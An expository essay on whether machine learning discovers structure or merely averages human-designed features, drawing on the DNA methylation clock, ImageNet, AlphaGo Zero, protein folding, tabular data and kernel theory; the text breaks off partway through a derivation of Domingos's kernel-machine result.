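# Do machine learning systems discover structure in data, or only average over features that people designed?

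## What is the dispute about?

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A programmer sets up a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the formula's outputs match the examples. Such programs can recognise faces, translate and write text, but people disagree about where their success comes from. One camp holds that the programs only blend examples that people had already described in well-chosen terms, so the people who chose the terms made the discovery. The other camp holds that training can reveal structure in the world that nobody supplied. The dispute conflates several questions. A case from biology shows most of them, though it doesn't involve a neural network.

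### A clock made of DNA marks

Cells attach small chemical marks called methyl groups to their DNA, often at CpG sites, where the letter G follows the letter C. The methylation level of a site is the fraction of DNA copies in a sample that carry the mark there. Steve Horvath, a geneticist and biostatistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to know whether these levels could be used to estimate a person's age from any tissue. For *DNA methylation age of human tissues and cell types* (2013), he pooled 7,844 non-cancer samples from 82 public data sets, covering 51 tissues and cell types. The samples had been measured with two commercial arrays, which covered about 27,000 and 450,000 sites. He kept the 21,369 sites that both arrays measured in the same way and that had few missing values.

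He then fitted a weighted sum:

F(age) ≈ w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Here m₁, m₂ and so on are the methylation levels, the w's are the weights, and F is a rescaling of age that Horvath chose, since the marks change fast in childhood and more slowly afterwards. His fitting method, the elastic net, looks for the weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty:

λ₁(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) + λ₂(w₁² + w₂² + …)

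The absolute values in the penalty push most weights to exactly zero, leaving 353 sites with nonzero weights. On 32 data sets not used in the fitting, predicted and true age correlated at 0.96, and half the predictions fell within 3.6 years of the true age.

A sceptic can say that people made the discovery here. Biologists already knew that methylation drifts with age, and had documented it in salmon, rats and mice. Engineers decided which sites the arrays would measure. Horvath chose the samples, the target, the rescaling and the linear form. The regression only assigned weights, and every quantity in the finished formula was one that people had listed beforehand.

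The opposite reading, that the regression discovered structure in the data, is just as easy to support. Nobody had specified which sites it should use, and Horvath notes that nobody yet knew whether a single predictor could work for all tissues. The signal is also faint. Between people under 35 and people over 55, the average change across the 353 sites is 0.032 on the scale from 0 to 1. The formula also gave sensible answers for material outside the training set. It predicted an age near zero for embryonic stem cells and for adult cells that researchers had reprogrammed into stem cells. In blood from chimpanzees and bonobos, predicted and true age correlated at 0.9.

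The clock also did badly on some tissues, with a median error of 18 years in muscle and 12 in heart tissue. It was less accurate for gorillas than for chimpanzees. In tumours, the correlation between its predictions and the patient's age fell to 0.15, and the predictions were 36 years too high on average. A later review, *From the lab to lifestyle*, adds that the clock is also weak on diverse populations and extreme ages, and questions how well it reflects biological ageing rather than chronological age.

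Both readings describe the study accurately, but they differ over which part of the work counts as "discovery". The other terms in the dispute are used just as loosely. Horvath calls his sum a "weighted average", but regression weights, unlike those in an average, can be negative and need not add up to one. His sum also combines measurements from the new sample, whereas averaging in the strict sense combines the answers from training examples, which here are other people's ages.

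### Features, networks and hidden causes

Features are quantities, computed from the input, that a model uses to make its prediction. *A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) gives the example of a spam filter with one feature for each word in the dictionary, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. Feature engineering means choosing or building features by hand before training. Horvath's regression selected among features that people had provided and built none of its own.

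Neural networks at least have room to build some. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers x and computes a new list

h = σ(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and σ is some simple bend, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The next layer does the same to h, and the last one produces the answer. Without the bends, the whole chain would collapse into one weighted sum like Horvath's.

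Training usually works by gradient descent. The weights start out random. A loss L measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. For each weight w, the computer works out how L would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η setting the size of the step. It repeats this a great many times. People specify the inputs, the desired answers and the shape of the network, but ordinarily nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute.

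A layer encodes an input as a list of numbers, h. The list is called a representation, and the numbers in it are called activations. Each layer's representation supplies the features for the next layer. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) summarises findings that, in networks that classify images, early layers detect edges and textures while deeper ones recognise objects and scenes. Much of the dispute is about what the activations in these intermediate layers stand for.

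To ask that precisely, one needs a picture of where data come from. Write

x = g(z)

where x is the recorded data, z is the set of hidden causes, and g is everything that happens between the causes and the record. A latent variable is a part of z: it helped to produce the data but does not itself appear in them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The robot's position in the living room belongs to z. The lens and the electronics belong to g, and the pixels are x. No pixel records the position, yet all of them depend on it. The network turns the pixels into activations h, and one can then ask whether some simple function of h returns the robot's place on a floor plan. If so, the network contains a world model in the sense of Li and colleagues.

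The picture also fits the clock, although age was not the latent variable. Age helped to produce the methylation levels, but Horvath already had the ages and used them as training answers. A better candidate is whatever process in the cell makes the marks drift. Horvath proposes that the clock measures the accumulated work of an "epigenetic maintenance system" that keeps the marks stable, and he reports supporting data from tumours. He came up with that hypothesis himself, and it does not appear in the clock's 353 weights.

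### Four claims in one slogan

The slogan that machine learning "only averages over features people designed" packs together at least four claims:

1. The inputs are human-made. People chose what to measure, how to encode it and what to count as a right answer.
2. The computation is averaging. A prediction for a new case is a blend of the answers to old ones.
3. The internals hold nothing beyond the inputs.
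4. The result fails away from the training data.

People tend to argue for one of these and conclude another, but none of them follows from the rest.

The inputs are plainly human-made in the case of the clock, and partly so even for photographs, because a camera processes the image before anyone sees it. But this does little to settle whether a system discovers structure in those inputs. Galileo still discovered Jupiter's moons even though he chose where to point his telescope.

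The nearest-neighbour method is a clear case of averaging, whether its inputs are hand-picked measurements or raw pixels. To estimate someone's age, it finds the five training samples most like theirs and averages the five ages. How well it works depends on how similarity is measured. Domingos imagines a task where the right answer depends on only two of 100 variables. Nearest neighbours found with all 100 give essentially random predictions, but the problem is easy with only the two relevant ones. The rule for combining the answers is the same in both cases and only the measure of similarity differs, which raises the question of where that measure came from. The same question arises for the theorem that networks trained by gradient descent are approximately kernel machines, which predict by adding up contributions from training examples according to a similarity score. If the score depends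 on a representation that formed during training, a network could have learned internal structure and still predict by something close to averaging.

The dispute is about whether training makes a latent variable easy to read from a network's internal state, h, when it was hard to read from the input, x. Li and colleagues include this condition in their definitions, calling a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could have read it straight from the input. Taken literally, the claim about internals is true of every network and uninteresting, because h is computed from x and cannot carry information about the hidden causes that x lacks. The same limit applies to a person looking at a photograph.

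How well a system predicts does not show whether it has discovered structure in the data. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. Horvath's clock has no intermediate layers, yet it works on chimpanzee blood. Conversely, a network might encode a robot's position accurately and still steer it badly in a new room, because the network's later layers relied on the colour of the carpet.

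A model can fail on some kinds of data unlike its training data and still work on others. The clock worked in another species but broke down in tumours. Such a failure also doesn't show that there was no real structure in the range where the model worked. Newtonian mechanics fails near the speed of light, but that doesn't mean it only averages over observations at lower speeds.

### Who has argued what

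The best-known sceptics make different claims. Judea Pearl is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he described the achievements of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) as curve fitting, "albeit complex and nontrivial". He objected that the regularities networks find are associations, which alone are not enough to predict what would happen if someone intervened. For example, data can show that low barometer readings and storms go together, but not whether forcing the needle down would bring rain. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), Pearl concluded that learning should draw on both data and "man-made models of how data are generated".

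In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview with his co-author, Pearl later conceded that he had overlooked that text can contain causal knowledge people wrote down, so a program trained on text can answer some causal questions by citing it. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. His concession advances the dispute more than it settles it, because people supplied this knowledge too.

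The linguist Emily Bender draws a different contrast, between form (marks on a page, bytes) and meaning, which she defines as the relation between form and something outside language. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) grants that the distribution of words gives a clue to which words are similar in meaning, but sees "nothing like understanding" in it. In May 2026, in *Stochastic Parrots*, she again described such models as systems that capture which bits of words tend to occur together. Most of this bears on the claim about internals, if "nothing beyond the inputs" means "nothing beyond patterns of form".

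François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, focuses on how networks generalise. An early post on the Keras Blog, *The limitations of deep learning*, compared a network to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper, with each layer making one simple movement. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, calls networks "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets" and says that they generalise by interpolation, meaning that they move between known cases along a curved surface they have learned. This is very different from averaging raw inputs. He grants that networks do a decent job of acquiring abstractions during training, but he thinks they can't recombine those abstractions when they meet something new. He makes an exception for systems that search or adjust themselves while working on a problem, which he says changed the situation from 2024.

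The usual reference for the other side is *Representation Learning*, a 2013 review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent. In Culcu's summary, *Representation Learning* defines the field as the discovery of transformations of the data that make useful information easier to extract when building a predictor. Training produces these transformations, so feature engineering is no longer the only source of features. But the definition is about usefulness, and a representation can be useful without matching anything in z. Culcu asks whether researchers regard learned structures as discovered or constructed, and classifies three of five papers as treating them as human constructions and none as treating them as real structures in nature. The distinction is a good one, but five papers classified by one reader are too few to show what the field believes.

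An intermediate position is that the structure is real, but human choices determine which part of it a machine learns. Domingos comes close to this view. He considers a yes-or-no function of 100 yes-or-no variables, with a million examples to learn from. That leaves 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ cases with unknown answers, and without further assumptions no method of filling them in beats a coin toss. Every learner therefore needs some inductive bias, a preference for certain solutions among all those that fit the data equally well. Learning works anyway because real-world functions are not drawn at random from all possible ones, and quite general assumptions, such as that similar cases have similar answers, often help a great deal.

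The clock fits this view rather well. According to *Biologically informed deep learning for explainable epigenetic clocks*, up to 2–14% of all CpG sites change consistently with age, far more than the 353 in Horvath's clock. *DNA Methylation, Aging, and Cancer Risk* explains that the absolute-value part of his penalty tends to keep only one site from a group of closely correlated ones, while the squared part lets more of them stay. Horvath also tried a version with just 110 of his sites, which had a median error of 4.2 years on the test data, compared with 3.6 for the full clock. The ageing signal was in the DNA whichever sites he used to read it, but which 353 ended up in the formula depended heavily on the makers of the arrays and the form of the penalty.

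## How much human design is in "raw" data, and what happens when it is taken out?

Photographs seem much less human-made than the inputs to the methylation clock. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described training an image-recognition network on the "raw RGB values of the pixels", meaning the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. In *The Death of Feature Engineering is Greatly Exaggerated*, Pete Warden, who spent over a decade working on graphics and image processing, disputes the word "raw" and lists what happens to a picture before any network receives it.

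### From sensor to photograph

A camera's sensor records a number at each point that rises roughly in proportion to the photons hitting it. But each point sits behind a filter that lets through only red, green or blue light, in a mosaic called a Bayer pattern. Software has to estimate the two missing colours from neighbouring points to produce the even grid of three-colour pixels that people think of as an image. White balancing then shifts the colours to compensate for the tint of the light. Gamma correction bends the brightness scale. A common version is

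v = 255 · L^(1/2.2)

where L is the brightness as a fraction of the maximum and v is the number stored. A point at 1% of full brightness gets the value 31, whereas without the bend it would get 3. The curve spends far more of the 256 available values on dark areas, where the human eye is most sensitive to small differences.

Warden calls these steps "feature engineering for the human visual system" and suspects they help networks for the same reasons they help people. Gamma correction, for example, should make the difference between two materials vary less as the light changes. He offers this as an instinct and has no experiment on photographs to support it.

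Warden has better evidence from motion sensors. He was working with a team whose network recognised gestures using a sensor with a built-in algorithm that combined acceleration and rotation into an estimate of the device's orientation. Supply problems forced the team to switch sensors. The orientation estimates they could get from other sensors lagged behind the movement or drifted far off over time, and accuracy fell. The team recovered much of the loss by giving the network the separate acceleration and rotation readings instead. In another project, a gesture-controlled magic wand, processing the readings helped. Warden used them to reconstruct the wand's path and drew it as a picture, at first only to check whether his volunteers had made the right gesture. The model's accuracy improved when he gave it the pictures.

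One network replaced a hand-built step, and another benefited from adding one. Warden gives no accuracy figures for either case, and a larger network trained on more recordings might not have needed the pictures.

### Text, labels and selection

People also choose the form in which text reaches a network. Smerity's *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering* lists ways to encode the word "overfitting": as a prefix, root and suffix, as single letters, as overlapping pairs or triples of letters, as one position in a dictionary, or as a list of numbers. The letters make spelling easy to learn, while the prefix and root reveal part of the meaning. Most language models receive tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary fixed before training. A common way to build the vocabulary is to start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the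 most frequent neighbouring pair. People choose this procedure and the size of the vocabulary, but letter statistics determine which pieces it contains.

Labels involve much more human judgement. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on part of ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that online workers labelled. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), ImageNet's categories came from the noun hierarchy of WordNet, an existing database of English words. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes further choices made by the organisers of the yearly ImageNet competition. Each photograph in the classification task has only one label, so a picture of a strawberry and an apple might be labelled only "strawberry". To avoid penalising reasonable answers, the organisers let programs name five objects and counted the answer as correct if the label was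 among them. For a separate task, finding every object in a picture, they wrote a tree of questions by hand, starting with questions such as "is there an animal in the image?". They found this "surprisingly time-consuming", because ambiguous questions led to bad labels.

People also select what gets recorded and kept. Someone thought each scene was worth photographing and put the picture online. For the task of locating objects, the organisers discarded 3.5% of the images because it was unclear where one object ended and the next began, as in a bunch of bananas. A program trained on the rest therefore gets no examples of the images that people found hardest to label.

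Finally, people can change the examples to teach a learner what to ignore, which is called data augmentation. Krizhevsky and colleagues cut random squares of 224 by 224 pixels out of images of 256 by 256, and added their mirror images. This multiplied the training set by 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048, although the new examples were very similar to one another. They also varied the colours at random, because an object stays the same when the light changes, and this lowered the error rate by over one percentage point. The designers used mirror images to build in the knowledge that left and right rarely matter in photographs of objects, so the network didn't have to discover it. Mirroring would be a mistake for telling the letter b from d, because it turns one into the other.

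### Is any use of machine learning free of theory?

The philosopher Mel Andrews argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025) that examples like these are unavoidable, and that no use of machine learning in science is free of theory. Past observations never guarantee anything about new cases, so generalising from them, as machine learning does, always requires background assumptions. Even counting several events as instances of the same thing requires a concept of that thing. Andrews finds such assumptions in how people choose the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. As formal support, Andrews cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, as Domingos says, that every learner needs an inductive bias.

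Andrews also describes what can happen when scientists try to do without theory. Biologists often measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, use standard algorithms to reduce the results to a two-dimensional picture, and look for clusters of similar cells. The computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested this procedure on a known shape. The shape was unrecognisable in the resulting picture, which also contained groupings that the original did not have. A researcher who did not know the original shape could have mistaken those groupings for a discovery.

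This is good evidence that an unexamined method can produce structure that isn't in the world. The general argument proves less than it may seem to, because Andrews uses "theory" broadly enough to cover any domain knowledge or conceptualisation of what is being studied. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2026), in *Machine learning and theory-ladenness*, use the word more narrowly, to mean knowledge of the particular science in which a model is used. They argue that building a model mostly doesn't depend on theory in this sense, though they accept a weak form of dependence that they call "theory-infection". In an earlier draft, Termine and colleagues largely agree with Andrews that scientists need such theory to use a model, but say they don't need it to construct or train one. That is why the same methods transfer so easily between sciences.

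The theorems do not settle this disagreement, because an inductive bias such as a preference for smooth functions isn't a theory of proteins. The argument from induction also applies to human scientists, who would rarely discover anything if credit for a discovery belonged to whoever supplied the assumptions it needed. Andrews denies that reliance on theory comes in degrees, but the dispute about discovery depends on how much people put in and what that contributed.

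### What processing can and cannot add

Information theory gives a way to separate different kinds of human contribution. Let W be some fact about the world and X the recorded data. The mutual information between them is

I(W; X) = H(W) − H(W | X)

where H(W) is the uncertainty about W before seeing X, measured in bits, and H(W | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Now apply some fixed procedure T to the data. The data-processing inequality says that

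I(W; T(X)) ≤ I(W; X)

because anyone who has X can compute T(X) from it. So white balancing and gamma correction add nothing to what the sensor recorded about a scene, and rounding to 256 values loses some of it. Drawing the path of Warden's wand added no information about the gesture either.

But it did make the information easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains full information about the enemy's plans for someone with unlimited computing power, and practically none for anyone else. They therefore define information relative to a set V of models that the observer is able to use:

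I_V(X → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W | X)

H_V(W | X) is the smallest average prediction error any model in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(W) is the smallest without X. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If V contains every possible model, the difference H_V(W) − H_V(W | X) is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, processing X can increase this difference.

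Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin tosses, recorded as +1 or −1, and W is their product. The two tosses together determine W, but no weighted sum of them predicts W better than a constant, because each toss on its own is uncorrelated with W. If we add a third column containing x₁x₂, a weighted sum can predict W perfectly, even though the new column contains no information that wasn't already in the first two.

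The inequality also applies to the layers of a trained network. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that the representations in BERT, a language model from 2018, provably contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence, though in practice they are far more useful. An engineer who writes a feature and a network that learns one are therefore doing the same kind of work, so the inequality cannot be used to dismiss the network's contribution while crediting the engineer's.

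It also assumes that T is fixed, but in practice designers choose T using what they know. If a designer adds the column x₁x₂ because they already know that products matter, the column adds no information to any single record. But choosing that column passes on the designer's knowledge to the learner, which can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs.

Labels can add information more directly. The workers who label photographs know what dogs look like and what English speakers call them, and their labels add this knowledge to the training set. Selection can add information too. If people keep only photographs that clearly show a listed object, a picture's presence in the collection is evidence that it shows one of those objects.

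If a hand-built encoding only makes information easier to use, a learner with enough data and computing power should do well without it, while one with little of either should do worse. Researchers in several fields have run versions of this test.

### Vision without hand-built features

In the first ImageNet competition, in 2010, the winning team used features that researchers had designed over many years. One of these, SIFT, summarises the directions in which brightness changes around a point. The team combined SIFT with other features and trained a simple classifier on them. Its top-5 error, the share of test images whose label was not among the program's five guesses, was 28.2%. In 2012, the best entry that used hand-built features reached 26.2%, while the winning network, by Krizhevsky and colleagues, reached 15.3%.

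That winning figure was partly due to extra data, because two of the seven networks averaged to produce it had first been trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Averaging five networks trained only on the competition's 1.2 million images gave an error rate of 16.4%, and a single such network reached 18.2%. So even on equal data, learned features beat the hand-built ones by a wide margin. Error rates kept falling after that, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives 2.25% for the winner in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

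The network still contained a good deal of human design. Its first five layers use convolution, which applies the same small filters, 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer, at every position in the image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern useful in one place is useful elsewhere. Krizhevsky and colleagues call these assumptions "strong and mostly correct", and say that a network needs such prior knowledge because even a data set as large as ImageNet cannot specify the task. Smerity concludes that people had moved from engineering features to engineering architectures. But the filters themselves were learned, and they resemble the edge detectors that people used to write by hand.

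Later experiments removed some of these assumptions too. Vision transformers, introduced by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google in 2020, cut an image into square patches and have almost no built-in information about how the patches relate. They did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when trained only on the ImageNet competition data, but better when trained on hundreds of millions of images. We would expect this if convolution mainly reduces the amount of training data a network needs.

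In *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (2024), Duy-Kien Nguyen and colleagues removed the patches too. They gave a transformer single pixels as its units and left it to learn which pixels are neighbours. On small images it did at least as well as similar networks that used patches, but using pixels takes much more computation. A standard transformer compares every unit with every other, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of the usual size but 50,176 pixels. Using single pixels would therefore mean about 65,000 times as many comparisons.

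Tokens in language models similarly save computation. In *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta trained models with up to 8 billion parameters directly on bytes, the numbers that computers use to store text. The models group the bytes as they go, making the groups shorter where the next byte is hard to predict. They performed as well as a comparable token-based model trained with the same amount of computation, and could use up to 50% less computation when running. Language models evidently don't need a fixed vocabulary of tokens, though bytes still encode alphabets and spellings that people invented.

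### Go without human games

The most famous attempt to remove human data was in the board game Go. DeepMind's first version of AlphaGo learned from human games, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), skipped the human games and began with random moves. For each position, a neural network estimated the best moves and the probable winner. A search procedure used those estimates to explore continuations and choose a better move than the network alone would have suggested. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the actual winner, which made later searches stronger.

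AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Scientific American reported that it used four of Google's specialised processors, compared with 48 for the earlier version. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the strongest chess programs relied on scoring rules that human experts had refined over decades. Their successor program, AlphaZero, instead learned its own way of scoring chess positions by self-play.

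The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AlphaGo Zero was far from a blank slate. Its programmers had built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the layout of the board and the rules of the game. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position. They had to know to leave this out for chess, where it is false. Marcus contrasted the program with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. He inferred that AlphaGo Zero's superior play came partly from its extra built-in structure.

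His inventory is right, but his comparison is weaker because he had no results for the Atari system on Go and only suspected that DeepMind had tried it and failed. One important item on his list, the rules of the game, also turned out to be dispensable. A later DeepMind program, MuZero (2019), used tree search without being given rules to search with, and learned to predict the consequences of moves instead. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

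Marcus's list also leaves open where the knowledge of good play came from. The rules of Go fit on a page and contain no strategy. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so standard theory implies that the trained network contains hardly any information. Yet the network is large and plays better than any human. They resolve the puzzle by again considering observers with limited computing power, for whom computation can produce structure that was not apparent before. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for switching cells on a grid on and off produce shapes that travel across it in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell, but a limited one does better to learn about the shapes.

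AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a program can only return what people put into its data. The rules of Go determine in principle which moves are good, but no person had worked out what the program found. It is weaker evidence about learning from nature, because the rules gave the program a perfect simulator and an unambiguous winner for every game, and a biologist has neither.

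### Proteins

Protein folding is closer to ordinary science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. Andrews uses it to show that machine learning succeeds by drawing on theory. Besides the sequence, the program receives known structures of similar proteins as templates and an alignment of related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The program's designers also gave it a separate table representing the relation between every pair of amino acids, and the table and the alignment pass through 48 processing blocks together. They also added terms to the loss that reward correct orientations and penalise impossible bonds.

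Andrews shows that people used knowledge of proteins to build these parts, but not that all the parts were necessary. Later models dropped some of them. ESMFold, published by Zeming Lin and colleagues at Meta in 2023, uses neither the alignment nor the templates. It relies instead on a language model trained on protein sequences, whose internal representations hold some of the evolutionary information that an alignment would supply. Removing the alignment made predictions less accurate, especially for difficult proteins. On a set of recent structures, ESMFold scored 0.83 on average on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.88 for AlphaFold 2. On a harder set, it scored 0.68, compared with about 0.85 for AlphaFold 2.

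AlphaFold 3 (2024) kept the alignment but processed it much more lightly. It also predicted the positions of atoms directly, without its predecessor's special machinery for handling rotations, and extended the method to other molecules such as DNA and drugs. Apple's SimpleFold (2025) used only general-purpose transformer layers, with no table of pairs, yet came close to the specialised models on standard tests. But it trained on about nine million protein structures, most of them predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2. It also took its description of each sequence from a protein language model. Some of the biological design that Apple removed from the network therefore came back through the training data.

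All these models also depend on structures that laboratories determined experimentally over decades. Computation on sequences alone could replace those measurements only if the sequences already contained the same information.

### Tables

Tables of data, by contrast, contain a lot of human design, because people choose what each column records. A medical table might have one column for age and another for blood pressure, each chosen because it means something on its own. For years, neural networks did worse on such data than methods based on decision trees, which apply a series of tests to single columns, such as whether the patient is over 50.

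Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux investigated why in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022). They assembled 45 data sets, mostly with around 10,000 training rows. In one experiment on the numerical tables, they rotated the data at random, replacing the original columns with weighted mixtures of all of them:

x′ = Rx

where R is a rotation. Anybody who knows R can undo it, so by the data-processing inequality x′ contains exactly as much information as x. Nevertheless, the ranking reversed. The tree-based methods, which had been ahead, fell behind the neural networks.

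The reason is that a network's first layer computes σ(Wx + b). On the rotated data, a first layer with weights WRᵀ gives exactly the same output as one with weights W on the original data, since RᵀR is the identity. If the random starting weights favour no direction, training works equally well on either version. A tree can't compensate in this way because it splits on one column at a time, and after the rotation each column is a mixture of age, blood pressure and everything else, including columns that have nothing to do with the answer. The trees had been benefiting from the human choice of columns, which a standard network could not do.

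Networks have since caught up, partly by making use of a table's division into columns. In *Nature* in January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented a new version of TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables before being applied to real ones. It outperformed carefully tuned trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows, and a version released that November could handle 50,000. At the start of 2026, pretrained networks of this kind led on small and medium-sized tables, while trees remained hard to beat on large ones. TabPFN represents each cell of a table separately, so unlike a standard network it keeps the columns distinct. People also wrote the program that generates the artificial tables, including its assumptions about how one column can depend on others.

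### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued from such histories that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, he wrote, but in the long run general methods that use growing computing power work much better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that scale in this way. He wanted programs to discover things as people do, rather than contain what people have already discovered.

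The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere, into designing convolutional networks that recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture and into preparing enormous sets of labelled examples. He added that networks needed far more examples than a child does, and that researchers could not count on computing power growing as it had before.

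The experiments support Sutton's claim that learning tends to replace human design. Hand-designed visual features, human Go games and fixed vocabularies could all be replaced, and removing the first two improved the results. Brooks is right that design moved into the network's architecture, and Sutton himself had acknowledged that modern vision networks use convolution. Vision transformers later removed some of that design too, but they needed much more data. Labels and measurements are harder to remove because they supply information that computation cannot.

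Language models apply a general method on an enormous scale, but in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton was not sure that they bear out his lesson. He agreed that they use massive computation, but said that they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, from the results of its own games, whereas a language model starts from what people have written.

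## Is a trained network an average of its training examples?

Whatever people put into the data, a model still has to produce answers for cases outside its training set. Sceptics often describe this step as averaging, and some methods do average their training examples.

### Averaging by hand

Kernel averaging, which statisticians call the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, is a smoother version of the nearest-neighbour method. A kernel is a function K(x, xᵢ) that scores how similar the new case x is to the training case xᵢ. If yᵢ is the known answer for xᵢ, the prediction is

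f(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where Σᵢ means adding up over all the training cases. Dividing by the total score makes the weights on the answers sum to one. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which with a width of 1 is

K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2)

It is always positive and falls off quickly with distance, so the prediction is an average in the strict sense.

Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the training cases are x = 0, 1 and 3, with answers 0, 1 and 9. For x = 2, the similarity scores are 0.14, 0.61 and 0.61. Dividing by their total gives weights of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, and a prediction of about 4.5, compared with the true value of 4. For x = 6, the case at x = 3 gets 99.97% of the weight and the prediction is about 9, but the true value is 36. Changing the width of the Gaussian can't raise the prediction above 9, because an average can't be larger than the largest number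 in it.

Now fit the formula y = wx² instead, choosing the w that gives the smallest total squared error. That value is

w = Σᵢ xᵢ²yᵢ / Σᵢ xᵢ⁴ = (0 + 1 + 81) / (0 + 1 + 81) = 1

so the prediction for x = 6 is 36, which is exactly right. But if we substitute the expression for w, this prediction also turns out to be a weighted sum of the training answers:

f(6) = 36w = Σᵢ (36xᵢ²/82) yᵢ ≈ 0.44 × 1 + 3.95 × 9 ≈ 36

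The result falls outside the range of the answers because the weights add up to 4.39 instead of one. Fitting a straight line through the origin, y = wx, gives a third weighted sum.

| Method | Weight on the answer 1 | Weight on the answer 9 | Prediction for x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel average | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 9.0 |
| y = wx | 0.60 | 1.80 | 16.8 |
| y = wx² | 0.44 | 3.95 | 36.0 |

The formula y = wx² does best because x² is the right feature for this problem, and here a person supplied it. Knowing that a prediction is a weighted sum of training answers therefore tells us little about how good it will be on new cases, which depends much more on the features.

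### Domingos's theorem

A kernel machine is a model of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where the coefficients aᵢ can be positive or negative and b is a constant. Usually people choose K in advance and training only sets the aᵢ and b. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that training a neural network leads to a formula that looks almost the same.

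The proof needs little more than the chain rule. Let f_t(x) be the network's output for input x after training for a time t. Assume that the steps of gradient descent are so small that the weights move continuously, which is called gradient flow:

dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ

Take the loss to be half the total squared error, and write rᵢ(t) = yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ) for the error that remains on example i. Then

dwⱼ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ(t) · ∂f_t(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ

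Each example pushes on each weight, and the push is stronger when the remaining error is large and when the weight has a large effect on the output for that example. Now take any new input x. The output for x changes only because the weights change, so

df_t(x)/dt = Σⱼ ∂f_t(x)/∂wⱼ · dwⱼ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ)

where

K_t(x, x′) = Σⱼ ∂f_t(x)/∂wⱼ · ∂f_t(x′)/∂wⱼ

K_t is the tangent kernel. It is large when the same small changes to the weights would move the outputs for x and x′ in the same direction. Adding up the changes from the start of training to the end, at time T, gives

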